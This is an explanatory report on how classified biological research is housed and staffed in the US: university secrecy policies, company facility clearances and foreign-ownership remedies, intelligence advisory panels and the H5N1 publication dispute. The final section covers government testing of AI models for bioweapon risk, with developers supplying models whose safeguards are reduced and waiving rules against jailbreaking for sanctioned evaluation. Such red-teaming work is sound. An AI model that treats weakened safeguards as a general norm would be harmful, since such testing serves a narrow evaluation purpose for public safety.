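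Suppose researchers want to know whether antibodies from vaccinated people still recognize a viral protein with a classified mutation. They could test a harmless fragment of the protein without high containment, but the room would have to be secure because the fragment carries the mutation. If they need to grow the virus itself, they need a laboratory that is both secure and high-containment, and only a handful of sites are both.

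Researchers can sometimes avoid the last step by dividing the work. A cleared scientist could send numbered samples to an open BSL-3 laboratory, whose staff would run a standard test and return the results without learning where the samples came from. This works when neither the sample nor the choice of test reveals classified information. It fails for Hale, because anyone who sequenced her virus would find the mutation. It also raises a safety problem, because staff need to know whether a pathogen they handle resists the vaccine meant to protect them.

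A project limited to desk work costs far less to house. The secure suite described above would cost about $1 million, less than 1 percent of the 2007 estimate for NBACC, and its occupants would need no select agent registration. However, desk work leaves more uncertainty. Hale can say that the reported mutation would probably make the vaccine less effective, but a protein that looks different in a model may still be close enough for antibodies to recognize, and a mutation that lets the virus escape antibodies may also leave it unable to spread.

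## Can universities and biotechnology companies take on classified work?

Universities and biotechnology companies can take on classified work if they obtain a facility clearance. Many leading universities refuse to have it on campus, though, and some send it to separate laboratories. The difficulties for companies are usually more practical. They have to find a sponsor, limit the power of foreign investors, and justify the expense when most of their income will come from medicine.

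President Reagan's 1985 directive left government-funded research open unless an agency classifies it, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*. But universities decide for themselves whether to accept classified contracts.

### Bans on campus

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969, last revised in 2016) bars any research program that requires secrecy. A program violates the policy if Stanford can't publish the documents that establish the program, or if a sponsor is likely to restrict publication for more than 90 days. It also violates the policy if a group member without access to confidential data couldn't take part fully in the important intellectual work.

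Stanford makes a narrow exception for national security information that is peripheral to a project. Some investigators may consult it if colleagues without access can still do all the intellectually important work and the results stay publishable. Dr. Hale's assessment of the vaccine-resistant virus, from the earlier example, would not qualify, because the secret mutation is the subject of the work and her foreign doctoral student could not take part without knowing it.

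Harvard also generally refuses classified research, but its *Openness in Research* (2014) allows rare exceptions in areas crucial to the university's educational and research mission if the school's dean and the vice provost for research approve.

MIT's provost could approve classified projects on campus but approved none between 1975 and 2002, when a faculty committee reviewed the policy after the September 11 attacks. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) recommended that MIT conduct no classified research and store no classified documents on campus. It would still let the government use campus expertise and equipment in an emergency, for example to analyze biological material forensically, but only for a short, fixed period.

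The universities' reasons mostly concern how secrecy would affect people outside the secret project. A doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read and other scientists can cite. Stanford won't accept a secret thesis. The MIT committee thought that students in fields close to classified work were more likely to have the government classify their results partway through their research. Chan and colleagues reported that the government had on rare occasions classified the results of unclassified research, and that this had affected student theses.

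Promotion is a problem for similar reasons. Stanford ignores any scholarly work that its whole faculty advisory board can't examine, so a young professor could spend three years on an excellent secret study that wouldn't count toward promotion. MIT's committee pointed out that department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff's classified work. Secret work can also hinder the publication of unclassified research, because a paper may need government review if one of its authors also does classified work.

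Foreign students and staff would be unable to enter some laboratories or attend some meetings, and the committee feared this would create two classes of people on campus. The objection is especially strong in biology, where most postdocs hold temporary visas.

### Laboratories away from campus

A university can avoid some of these problems by running a separate laboratory for classified research. MIT has done this since the early 1950s at Lincoln Laboratory, which is at Hanscom Air Force Base and belongs to the university. In fiscal 2018 the laboratory had 3,884 staff and $1.03 billion in funding (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2019). It had a Top Secret facility clearance, according to its *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019).

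MIT's professors can also do classified work at Lincoln. In 2002 the committee estimated that as many as 75 faculty members held clearances, mostly through outside organizations such as the Energy Department and the Air Force. It wanted MIT to hold clearances for professors who needed them and to arrange access to classified material at Lincoln or at Draper, an independent laboratory near the campus.

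The separation from campus isn't complete. Lincoln's contract required the laboratory to get government approval before releasing any information, classified or not, and the committee warned that a professor who collaborated with Lincoln staff might have to submit campus papers for review too. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* tells researchers that restricting the work to US citizens and other authorized people can exclude students and postdocs.

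Johns Hopkins has a similar arrangement with its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which began in 1942 with work on fuses for antiaircraft shells. Steven Muller, who became president of Johns Hopkins in 1972, wrote in a 1989 article, *The Laboratory Within the University*, that APL was the only campus where the university permitted classified work. The laboratory had about 2,800 staff and took in more than $300 million a year. Johns Hopkins kept control through cleared administrators and a committee of cleared trustees, and it refused any contract too secret for them to know about. It also refused to develop biological weapons.

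APL also benefited the university scientifically. Muller counted about 100 people from APL, the engineering school and the medical school working on some 40 joint biomedical projects. But APL attracted protests, cost the university some donations and depended on a Navy contract that came up for funding every year. Muller doubted that Johns Hopkins would agree to start such a laboratory from scratch unless the government urgently needed it and the university could expect it to go as well as APL had.

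The University of Nebraska did start one from scratch, and biological defense is one of its specialties. The National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI) is a separate nonprofit that supports the university, and U.S. Strategic Command has sponsored it since 2012. Under the University of Nebraska System's *Board of Regents Policies* (2026), professors can take consulting appointments at NSRI for up to three years while remaining full-time university employees. They must submit papers for government review at least 30 days before sending them to a journal, and NSRI may forbid them to publish some or all of the work.

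NSRI's biological defense team is small. NSRI (2026) advertised more than 235 years of combined experience and an average of 17 years per person, which implies about 14 people. It listed five recent or active task orders but did not say how many were classified. The team can draw on university facilities, including a Lincoln campus center that develops and tests biological production processes, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2026).

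How useful an off-campus laboratory is to a biologist depends on its facilities. Lincoln Laboratory specialized in radar and electronics when the MIT committee studied it. The committee could imagine a similar laboratory for classified biology in the Boston area, but left open what part MIT would play.

Some universities permit classified research off campus. The University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* lets faculty do it only at government contracting agencies' facilities, which is probably more practical in New Mexico than in most states because Los Alamos and Sandia are both there. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* also permits research with classified information off campus but makes researchers responsible for obtaining their own clearances, so a researcher there would need an outside agency or company to sponsor her.

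### Approval one project at a time

Johns Hopkins University now reviews classified and restricted projects individually. It ordinarily strikes out any contract clause that lets a sponsor veto publication, but it makes an exception for projects that pass this review. According to *ORA Office Hours* (2025), a presentation from its medical school's research office, the security officer first works out whether the university has the facilities and resources for the contract. The scientist and the security officer then write a proposal, which goes to the relevant department chairs and deans and to a university committee. The scientist has to say where the work would take place, whether students or junior faculty would take part, and why the project is of academic interest.

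This is more flexible than the position Muller described in 1989, when Johns Hopkins would not accept any secret work in its academic divisions. The presentation doesn't give the number of projects the committee has approved, so it is hard to tell how much has changed in practice.

Other universities also allow exceptions. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* says the university generally turns down classified contracts but considers rare exceptions. The University of California has no system-wide ban, and most of its campuses have their own rules.

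Clearance to do classified work doesn't necessarily lead to many projects. The University of Kansas and Kansas State University had few classified projects when their governing board renewed its security arrangements, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Board of Regents resolutions allow continuation of top-secret research at KU, K-State*. Their leaders still wanted to keep the clearance because it let them compete for contracts.

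### Do the bans cost the government its best biologists?

Critics of the bans argue that the country needs its strongest scientists for defense and that a university shouldn't stop them from helping. The Stanford Review's *Reinstate Classified Research at Stanford*, an opinion article in a student publication, adds that academic freedom should include a professor's freedom to choose secret work. It also accuses Stanford of a double standard for insisting on openness about American military research while obscuring some of its foreign funding. In an earlier debate at Kansas, an engineering professor said restrictive rules were causing the university to pass up research it could have done (Lawrence Journal-World, *Task force working to develop new classified research policy*).

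MIT's committee conceded that more professors and students would take part in classified research if MIT allowed it on campus, and that secret programs can deteriorate without rigorous scrutiny from outside experts. But it argued that professors could provide that scrutiny as advisers and do their secret research off campus.

Working off campus suits classified advice better than classified experiments. A virologist from Stanford can fly to Washington to assess an intelligence report, but she can't bring her freezers, instruments and postdocs. Stanford also no longer has its own off-campus laboratory to offer her. It gave up the Stanford Research Institute, which had done classified work and is now an independent nonprofit, because of the ban on classified research.

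But lifting the bans would bring in fewer working groups than the critics suggest. Most biology postdocs would remain ineligible because of their citizenship, and the university would still need a facility clearance and a secure room. The change would most benefit American professors who already have cleared colleagues and want to do a modest amount of classified work close to home.

### Security in academic pathogen laboratories

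The evidence is mixed on whether university laboratories that hold select agents are well prepared for classified work. These laboratories already have locks, inventories and background checks, but little of the evidence concerns information security.

*Competing Responsibilities?* (2010), from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports on a meeting of university leaders, scientists and security officials. The participants found even the select agent rules hard to fit into academic life. New graduate students usually spend a few months in each of several laboratories before choosing one, but the background check took too long for that. Many scientists had stopped working with a pathogen after the government listed it as a select agent, possibly because of the cost and paperwork. Universities already had to comply with more than 30 sets of federal research rules that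 came with no money for compliance.

The participants also thought that inspections rewarded the wrong things. Inspectors used checklists to count barriers, databases and lists of staff, but alert colleagues sometimes mattered more. At one university, an animal rights activist dressed as a researcher tried to get into an animal facility and failed only because an employee noticed the person was wearing jewelry, which the laboratory didn't allow.

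These are accounts from one meeting sixteen years ago, and a stranger at the door is weak evidence of how well a laboratory protects its files. The select agent rules now require registered laboratories to control access to information about their agents and to protect the computers that run their security systems. A laboratory could meet those requirements and still keep its unpublished sequences on an ordinary university network, which would be unacceptable for classified data. MIT's committee thought even the select agent rules' restrictions on people conflicted with MIT's principles, so it suggested putting an end date on new contracts that came under the rules.

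### How a company gets a facility clearance

Companies and universities go through much the same process, which the federal industrial security rule sets out.

1. A sponsor makes the request. It tells DCSA which classified work it needs the company for. The government insists on a sponsor because DCSA investigates and then monitors each cleared company at public expense, and without classified work there is nothing to justify that expense. This makes it hard for newcomers, since agencies often prefer bidders who already have a clearance. A small biotechnology company may find it easier to start as a subcontractor to a cleared company, which can then sponsor it.

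2. The company documents its structure. It must be organized under American law and have a record of lawful conduct. It sends DCSA its legal papers, a chart of its owners, a list of its officers and directors, and Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about foreign interests.

3. Key executives get their own clearances. The senior management official, the security officer and the insider threat official must hold them at the same level as the organization's, according to the University of Missouri System's *Industrial Security Program*. At Missouri the senior management official is the president of the whole university system, and in a start-up it would ordinarily be the chief executive. The board can formally exclude other directors and officers from classified information, and they then need no clearance.

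4. DCSA looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. If it finds a significant risk, the company has to agree to a remedy before it can get its clearance.

5. The company signs a security agreement with the government. It accepts inspections and promises to report changes in its ownership, its leadership and its answers about foreign interests.

The executives' own clearances probably determine how long the process takes. Given the average waits for contractors, a company whose executives have never held clearances should plan for at least six to eight months unless DCSA grants an interim clearance. Hiring executives who are already cleared can save time.

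### How officials measure foreign ownership

No percentage of foreign ownership automatically disqualifies a company. Officials ask whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to gain access to classified information or harm the company's classified work, even if it has never tried to. A foreign interest can be a foreign government, a company organized abroad or any person who isn't a US national, including a permanent resident.

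A company must use Standard Form 328 to report foreign holdings, direct or indirect, of 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. It must also report non-citizens on its board or among its executives, foreigners with the power to choose directors, and debts to foreigners and contracts with them. It must report foreign income if 5 percent or more of its total income comes from a single foreign source, or 30 percent or more from foreign sources combined.

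DCSA then considers which country is involved, whether that country spies on American companies, whether a foreign government owns part of the investor, how sensitive the information is, and whether the company has obeyed export laws. A Norwegian pension fund that owns 8 percent of the company and has no say in management would cause less concern than a Chinese state fund that owns 6 percent and can veto the budget.

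### From a board resolution to a proxy board

The remedies become stricter as the foreign interest's power increases. The government sets no standard price or completion time for them, so the table's last column is an estimate based on what each remedy requires.

| Remedy | When it fits | What the foreign investor keeps | Classified information the company can see | Likely time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
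| Board resolution | The investor has no right to a board seat | Its shares and ordinary votes | No additional limit | Weeks; mainly legal fees |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but no effective control | Its seat, alongside at least one approved outside director | No additional limit | Several months; legal fees and a director's pay |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively controls the company | Some seats, but fewer than the outside directors have | Top Secret, intelligence and certain other categories ordinarily need a special government finding | Six months to more than a year; several directors and separate computer systems |
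| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor effectively controls the company | Its profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale | No additional limit | Six months to more than a year; at least three proxy holders or trustees and largely separate management |

In a board resolution, the directors acknowledge the foreign investor and certify that it will have no access to classified information. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to government-approved American citizens, who run the company largely independently of the owner. A voting trust is similar but also transfers legal title to the shares.

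The outside directors and proxy holders must be American citizens with no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner, and they need clearances. Retired officials and military officers are natural candidates, because those who still hold clearances can start sooner.

Suppose a small company has to pay three outside directors $50,000 each a year and a security officer $130,000. That comes to $280,000 before lawyers, computers or a secure room. If the company makes an 8 percent profit on classified contracts, it needs $3.5 million in contracts a year to cover those four people ($280,000 ÷ 0.08). It may be able to charge some of the expense to the government as overhead, which would lower that figure.

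### A start-up with three foreign ties

An imaginary company of 40 people designs antibodies against respiratory viruses. Its founder and chief executive is an Indian citizen with a green card who owns 35 percent. A Danish venture fund owns 20 percent and has a board seat, while American investors and employees own the rest. A contract laboratory in Shanghai does the animal testing. The Army wants the company to design an antibody against an engineered virus, using information marked Secret, and agrees to sponsor it.

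The first obstacle is that the founder can't get a clearance, so she can't remain the senior management official. She could hand that job to an American colleague and stay on as chief scientist, while the board excluded her from classified information. The company would then do the Army's project without the person who probably understands its technology best.

The founder's shares are also a problem because, together with the Danish fund's, they bring foreign ownership of the company to 55 percent, although she lives in Boston and has never worked with the fund before. If DCSA treats her and the fund as separate minority owners, a security control agreement may be enough. If it decides that she still effectively controls the company, she and the fund may have to accept a special security agreement. That agreement would allow ordinary Secret work, but if the information about the virus came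 from intelligence and carried an SCI marking, the company would usually need the special finding as well.

A proxy agreement would remove that limit but take control of the company away from its founder. Moving the project into a subsidiary would help keep staff and computers apart, but the parent's foreign owners would still count. The simplest remedy may be for the founder to become a US citizen. Her 35 percent would no longer be foreign, she could apply for a clearance herself, and the company would only have to address the fund's 20 percent stake and board seat.

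The Shanghai laboratory owns no part of the company, but the company must still report the contract. DCSA would want to know whether the laboratory could learn anything about the project or put pressure on the company by withholding results. The company couldn't send the laboratory an antibody whose design revealed the secret mutation. The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, will also limit when federal agencies can contract with companies that use listed Chinese biotechnology suppliers for the work.

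The company could probably find another laboratory. In BENS's *Biotechnology’s Security Frontier*, a set of interviews by a business group concerned with national security, the investor Ansbert Gadicke said American and European suppliers offer services similar to those of Chinese suppliers, though often at higher prices. Changing suppliers partway through developing a drug might mean repeating tests, so the company would do better to use an American laboratory for the Army project from the start.

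### Why a qualified company may still decline

BENS quotes Gadicke as saying that many biotechnology companies would welcome defense projects but lack the money for them, especially before they have a product to sell. Their investors show little interest in such work. He and the other two people interviewed are investors and would benefit from the government funding he recommends, but the companies' limited cash supports his claim. A company with two years of cash can't easily wait eight months for a clearance and then spend its scientists' time on an antibody that only the Army may ever buy.

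Secrecy also reduces the value of the results. A start-up raises money by showing its data to investors and larger drug companies, and it can't show them classified data. It might even be unable to use a discovery from the classified project in its own medicines. Its foreign scientists would have to stay out of the project, so it would need two teams instead of one.

The owners may also hope to sell the company to a large drug maker, many of which are foreign. A company with a facility clearance must tell DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer. DCSA can suspend the clearance if the buyer and the company don't agree on a remedy in time. A Swiss drug maker that wants the respiratory medicines could ask the company to give up the Army contract first.

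## What happened when officials brought outside biologists into secret matters?

Since the late 1990s, American officials have repeatedly asked biologists from universities and companies to help with secret questions. Participants say this worked best when a small group with clearances met regularly for years. A 2003 meeting with uncleared scientists ended in a dispute over a plan to classify the summary. In 2012 a government advisory board reversed its advice on two bird flu papers after a classified briefing, and outsiders still can't tell how much the briefing influenced the decision.

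### A standing panel at the Defense Intelligence Agency

In November 1998, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) set up a panel called BioChem 20/20 to work out how a hostile country or terrorist group might turn new science into biological or chemical weapons. Much of what is public about the panel comes from two hearings in November 2005 and May 2006, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *Bioscience and the Intelligence Community* (2007).

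Alan MacDougall, whose DIA office ran the panel, testified that more than 20 scientific and technical experts worked on it with analysts from the DIA and the CIA. The experts met every three months, answered questions in between and received only their expenses. By 2006 the group had published more than 30 papers. It also drafted the section on future threats for a 2003 National Intelligence Estimate on biological warfare, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies.

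David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the panel, said that frequent meetings had allowed the scientists and analysts to form close working relationships. David Franz, another member and former commander of the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, said the group needed several years to feel like a team, even though all its members were US citizens with common goals. He credited Relman and "four or five exceptional colleagues from academe" with giving the others the hard science they needed. University scientists were apparently a minority on the panel, which also drew on Fort Detrick, the weapons laboratories and other government bodies.

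Clearances limited what the members could see. More than seven years after the panel began, MacDougall described the members as holding Secret clearances "or higher", and the DIA was still upgrading them all to Top Secret. A member with only a Secret clearance could predict what a new gene-delivery method might make possible, but she could not check her prediction against the most restricted reports about a foreign laboratory.

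MacDougall called BioChem 20/20 probably the most effective collaboration between intelligence analysts and outside experts. He, Relman and Franz all had an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check whether the forecasts were right because the papers are classified. The fact that busy scientists kept coming for years without pay is better evidence of the program's value. But Relman also told the committee that outside panels had so far failed to meet the agencies' needs.

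### The CIA's meeting with uncleared microbiologists

The CIA tried a more open approach on January 23 and 24, 2003. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, brought leading microbiologists to Washington for an unclassified discussion of bioterrorism with the CIA's strategic assessments group. According to Brickley's *CIA openness report to be classified?*, the organizers admitted people without top clearances so they could hear from scientists with little or no previous contact with security agencies.

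Afterward, a Research Council official emailed the participants to say that the CIA would be "assembling a short, classified summary" of the meeting. The scientists responded with many questions. Those without clearances could not have read or corrected the summary of their own discussion.

The CIA may have had a defensible reason for the secrecy. A list of the dangers that most worry leading microbiologists could help an attacker more than their separate remarks would, and the rules allow officials to classify a compilation on that basis. But the agency had invited people who worked in the open and told them about the secrecy only after they had spoken.

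Brickley mentioned a possible reversal by the CIA, which did release a short unclassified paper in November 2003. *The Darker Bioweapons Future* summarized the views of life scientists whom the National Academy of Sciences had convened for the same CIA group, almost certainly at the January meeting. The scientists had warned that some engineered agents could be worse than any known disease, and that the government might need a different kind of relationship with biologists.

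Petro wrote in *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, an article in the CIA's journal, that contact between the intelligence and life science communities had been "nearly nonexistent". He was then a graduate student at a military intelligence college. He wanted the intelligence agencies to initiate contact, and proposed that they share threat information with cleared life scientists and pass unclassified data about dangerous biological agents to researchers developing defenses. In return, he thought, the agencies might attract more young biologists and hear sooner when a foreign researcher made a suspicious request for materials.

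Petro also described a case in which scientists withheld information without classifying it. The National Academies removed a chapter from a 2002 study of agricultural bioterrorism after its authors and the Agriculture Department agreed that it could help an attacker. The authors took part in that decision, whereas the microbiologists at the CIA meeting learned of the agency's plan by email.

### Do biologists fall out of date inside intelligence agencies?

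In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. President Bush had appointed it after the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had such weapons. Its recommendations included a biological sciences advisory group for the intelligence agencies, and the House hearings covered why the agencies needed one.

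Relman argued that the agencies couldn't rely on their own biologists. Historically, they had invested mostly in expertise in the physical sciences and recruited few biologists. They then spread those few across large organizations, gave them huge portfolios and often moved them to unrelated or administrative jobs. Cut off from daily conversation among researchers, the biologists could no longer recognize the cutting edge or predict where the field was going. Relman wanted the agencies to hire many more people with doctorates and recent research experience, and perhaps to send them back to laboratories regularly. He also wanted a strong outside group.

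Franz gave another reason good scientists didn't stay. Researchers like to publish and get lasting credit for their work, but analysts interpret other people's data and can rarely tell anyone what they concluded. He suggested letting analysts spend up to a third of their time in universities, companies or other government laboratories, and counting publications in their performance reviews.

Officials replied at the second hearing, six months later. Bruce Pease, who directed the CIA's office for weapons intelligence, said that few of the outside experts who had spoken to the committee fully understood the agencies' capabilities. His office had more than doubled its number of biological warfare analysts over several years. Of its biological and chemical warfare analysts, 94 percent had degrees in relevant technical fields and 57 percent had a master's degree or doctorate. Analysts could take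 time off for technical training, and leading researchers briefed them on new work every quarter. In 2005 a related program held 11 conferences, each lasting two or three days, on topics relevant to biological weapons.

This answers the complaint about hiring better than it answers the complaint about falling out of date, because a doctorate shows only what an analyst knew when she finished it. None of the officials said how long their biologists stayed, how many had recently worked in a laboratory or how often they changed jobs. The 57 percent also includes both chemists and biologists. Kenneth Brill, who directed the National Counterproliferation Center, a coordinating body under the Director of National Intelligence, told the committee that his center was reviewing the agencies' retention strategies. Petro wrote that the agencies had "long struggled" to keep a core of bioscience expertise.

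The officials' better argument was that they lacked information about intentions more than scientific knowledge. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, so analysts need to know what the owners intend, which is usually a closely guarded secret with little technical content. Brill compared tracking everyone who works with risky technology to "looking for hay in a haystack". Pease called biological weapons, especially in terrorists' hands, the hardest intelligence target of his career. Charles Allen, the intelligence chief at the Department of Homeland Security, said analysis without collected information was only "an educated guess", so he wanted any new effort to begin with collection.

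Franz agreed that intent mattered most, but he thought scientists were often well placed to discover it. He had inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq and visited Russian laboratories under a 1992 agreement. He said the formal visits to Russia built "walls of silence and suspicion", while later joint research on disease made the Russians more open. This is one man's experience, and he acknowledged that the joint research had not reached the Russian defense ministry's laboratories. Pease agreed in part, telling the committee that people who could speak a potential source's technical language were rare and valuable.

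In a case Pease described, intelligence agencies received allegations that a foreign adversary was deliberately releasing West Nile virus while it was spreading in the United States. The CIA needed working epidemiologists to test the claim, and the agencies quickly asked the CDC to look for signs of unnatural spread. The pattern turned out to be natural.

Relman's argument applies less to the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center at Fort Detrick, which witnesses at the first hearing praised. Its chief scientist, a Dr. Miller, said that military virologists, toxicologists and other specialists came for three years and learned intelligence work. That is short enough that most would still know their fields when they left. Miller thought civilian agencies could send people on similar tours. The armed forces can easily draw specialists from their own medical services, but the CIA has no comparable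 supply of biologists.

### The advisory group that followed

The government accepted the Silberman-Robb recommendation. In May 2006 Brill told the House committee that he was setting up a permanent panel of leading experts, with access to a wider network of cleared scientists. The panel would report through him to the Director of National Intelligence, and all its members would need clearances so that they could work on the hardest problems.

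Relman had asked for more than that. He wanted the group to see any relevant intelligence, choose some of its own subjects, publish some of its work openly and share results with foreign counterparts. Brill did not say whether the group could publish anything or begin its own studies, and even its charter was classified.

The panel was created as the Biological Sciences Experts Group. There is little public evidence of how often the agencies consulted it or whether it ever changed their conclusions, so its example can't show whether a permanent cleared panel solves the problem Relman described.

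John Linder, the subcommittee's chairman, also suggested giving clearances to state public health leaders. Allen replied that his department could already sponsor people who needed Secret access. He said this was "not a big issue" because most of what the department sent to the states was sensitive but unclassified. Earlier in the hearing, Linder had asked Pease why any information from the life sciences had to be secret. Pease said the overwhelming majority should be unclassified, at least where it concerned healing disease.

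These answers suggest that secrets in this field often concern who is doing something and how the United States found out, while the underlying biology is public. An agency can then ask an uncleared scientist whether a technique would work without saying why it wants to know. The scientist's answer will be less useful if it depends on details the agency has to leave out.

### Why secret biodefense needs outside reviewers

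The experts in these cases helped the government understand foreign threats. Gerald Epstein, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wanted outsiders to review the government's own secret research as well.

Epstein (2007), in *Biodefense in the Department of Homeland Security FY08 Science and Technology Budget*, told a House subcommittee that little biodefense research was classified. Most of it took place openly at NIH, whose program was far larger than all of the Department of Homeland Security's biodefense work, classified or not. But he expected the department's classified projects to be among the most controversial in biodefense, because few people could check whether they were scientifically sound or legal.

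The legal question arises because the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, allows work with dangerous agents for protective purposes. A defensive program may need to know what an attacker could do, but almost any weapons experiment could be excused as a way to find out. Epstein proposed a stricter test, under which officials would have to show that a project would directly inform a particular decision or add to a particular capability for protection.

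The department had its own reviewers, some with no connection to the projects they examined, but Epstein thought outsiders would still not regard an internal review as independent. He argued that confidence would grow as more cleared people outside the department, and even outside the government, examined the work. He also wanted the United States to share information about its program with other countries. He thought this should be easier because the United States had no offensive program to protect.

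Cleared reviewers can't publish what they find, so the public has to take their word for it, and a foreign government has little reason to trust them. But they can catch a badly designed experiment or object to a project that fails the protective test. The government would need reviewers who have clearances, know the science and are independent of the program, and such people are probably scarce in biology. To increase their number, Epstein urged the department to get clearances for more of its graduate fellows, who had to be US citizens, and to brief them on classified threats early in their careers.

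### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another, and the groups' papers identified mutations that might let it spread more easily between people.

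The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises it on research that could be misused, to examine the papers before publication. Relman and Franz were members. In December 2011 officials announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

Classification would have been the official way to keep those details secret, but it was poorly suited to these two projects. The 1985 directive called for deciding whether to classify research before awarding grants, and NIH had funded both projects as open research. The government can also classify only results it owns or controls, which ordinarily excludes those of its grantees.

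Fouchier's position made classification even less practical. He had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and a journal had copies of his manuscript. He was also a Dutch scientist in a Dutch laboratory, so if the United States had classified its own copy, American law would still have left him free to discuss the work in Rotterdam. The Dutch government had more power over him. It required him to get an export license before he sent the revised paper to the journal, and he applied under protest.

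The board had hoped the missing details could still go to scientists and health officials who needed them, including those watching for the same mutations in wild viruses. American officials couldn't find a workable way to do this. Export laws complicated sending unpublished details abroad, and someone might have used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the government's copies. Relman and Michael Imperiale, another board member, later proposed a plan for controlled sharing.

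In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again on March 29 and 30. This time it considered revised manuscripts, heard from both scientists and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. It then voted for publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

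The secret briefing may have changed some votes, but any of several other developments since December could have persuaded a member without it. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, and Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die, contrary to what many people had assumed. The government had also just issued a new policy for reviewing risky research, and officials had found no way to share the details selectively.

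Six members heard the same briefing and still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH that the organizers had arranged the meeting to favor publication and that the classified briefing was incomplete and nearly useless. He was on the losing side, and intelligence officials could not answer him in public without revealing what they had said. Clearances let the board hear the government's secret assessment of the threat, but the public could not judge its quality.

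### Government biologists without clearances

The problem also affects federal employees. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the main report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, concludes that too few of those who work on biotechnology have clearances. Some experts at the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services can't receive classified information that would be highly relevant to their jobs. The two departments also lack the staff and systems to get such information promptly to employees with clearances.

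Since the health department can classify documents itself, it can create secrets that some of its own specialists are not allowed to read. An official there might decide how to regulate a new technology without knowing that intelligence agencies have seen a foreign government trying to misuse it.

The commission did not say how many employees lack the clearances they need or how long cleared staff wait for documents. Although it was pressing Congress to spend more on biotechnology, it was better placed than most to notice the problem because it had reviewed classified and unclassified material and consulted more than 1,800 people and organizations.

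It asked Congress to require the departments to give the right people clearances. It also wanted agencies to maintain a "bench" of outside biotechnology experts with clearances, including former federal employees where possible. The government pays to investigate its biologists, who may lose their clearances when they leave. Keeping some of them as advisers would let it continue to benefit from the investigations it paid for, although the knowledge of a former official who no longer does research could become outdated, as Relman described.

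Staff at the security agencies have clearances but few opportunities to learn new biology. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission recommended that the Director of National Intelligence offer courses for intelligence staff who cover the subject. It also wanted the health, agriculture and energy departments to define the skills their biotechnology staff need and retrain them every two or three years. Such courses could keep analysts informed about major developments, but Relman had wanted biologists inside the agencies to have regular contact with working researchers, and perhaps to return to the laboratory.

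## How do these limits affect classified testing of AI models for biological risk?

The US government tests advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and its agreements with several leading developers allow classified testing. The government has not disclosed whether it has ever run a biological test in a classified setting. Much of the work in such a test does not require classified information. The shortage of cleared biologists matters most when testers choose which threats to examine and when they judge a model's answers. A realistic trial with human volunteers would be almost impossible if every volunteer needed a clearance.

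### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST in the Commerce Department, leads the government's testing. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its testing use the older name.

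CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST didn't say how many concerned biology.

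Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. In slides from March, NIST (2026) said that companies also waive the rules that would normally forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards, and that CAISI shares its results with them confidentially. The slides list biology, chemistry and cybersecurity among the subjects of CAISI's national security evaluations.

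NIST says the May agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means they allow classified testing but don't make it standard. A company could sign one and still have all its biological tests done on ordinary computers.

CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which started in November 2024. Its first members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and NIH, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Some of the laboratories are outside the nuclear weapons complex, such as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

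These partners can supply cleared staff and secure rooms that CAISI would struggle to pay for. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A secure suite for five or six biologists would cost about $1 million, a tenth of that budget. The taskforce is less likely to solve the shortage of cleared biologists. NIH probably has more of the relevant scientists than any other member, but the biotechnology commission found that NIH's parent department had too few experts with clearances.

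### What has changed since May

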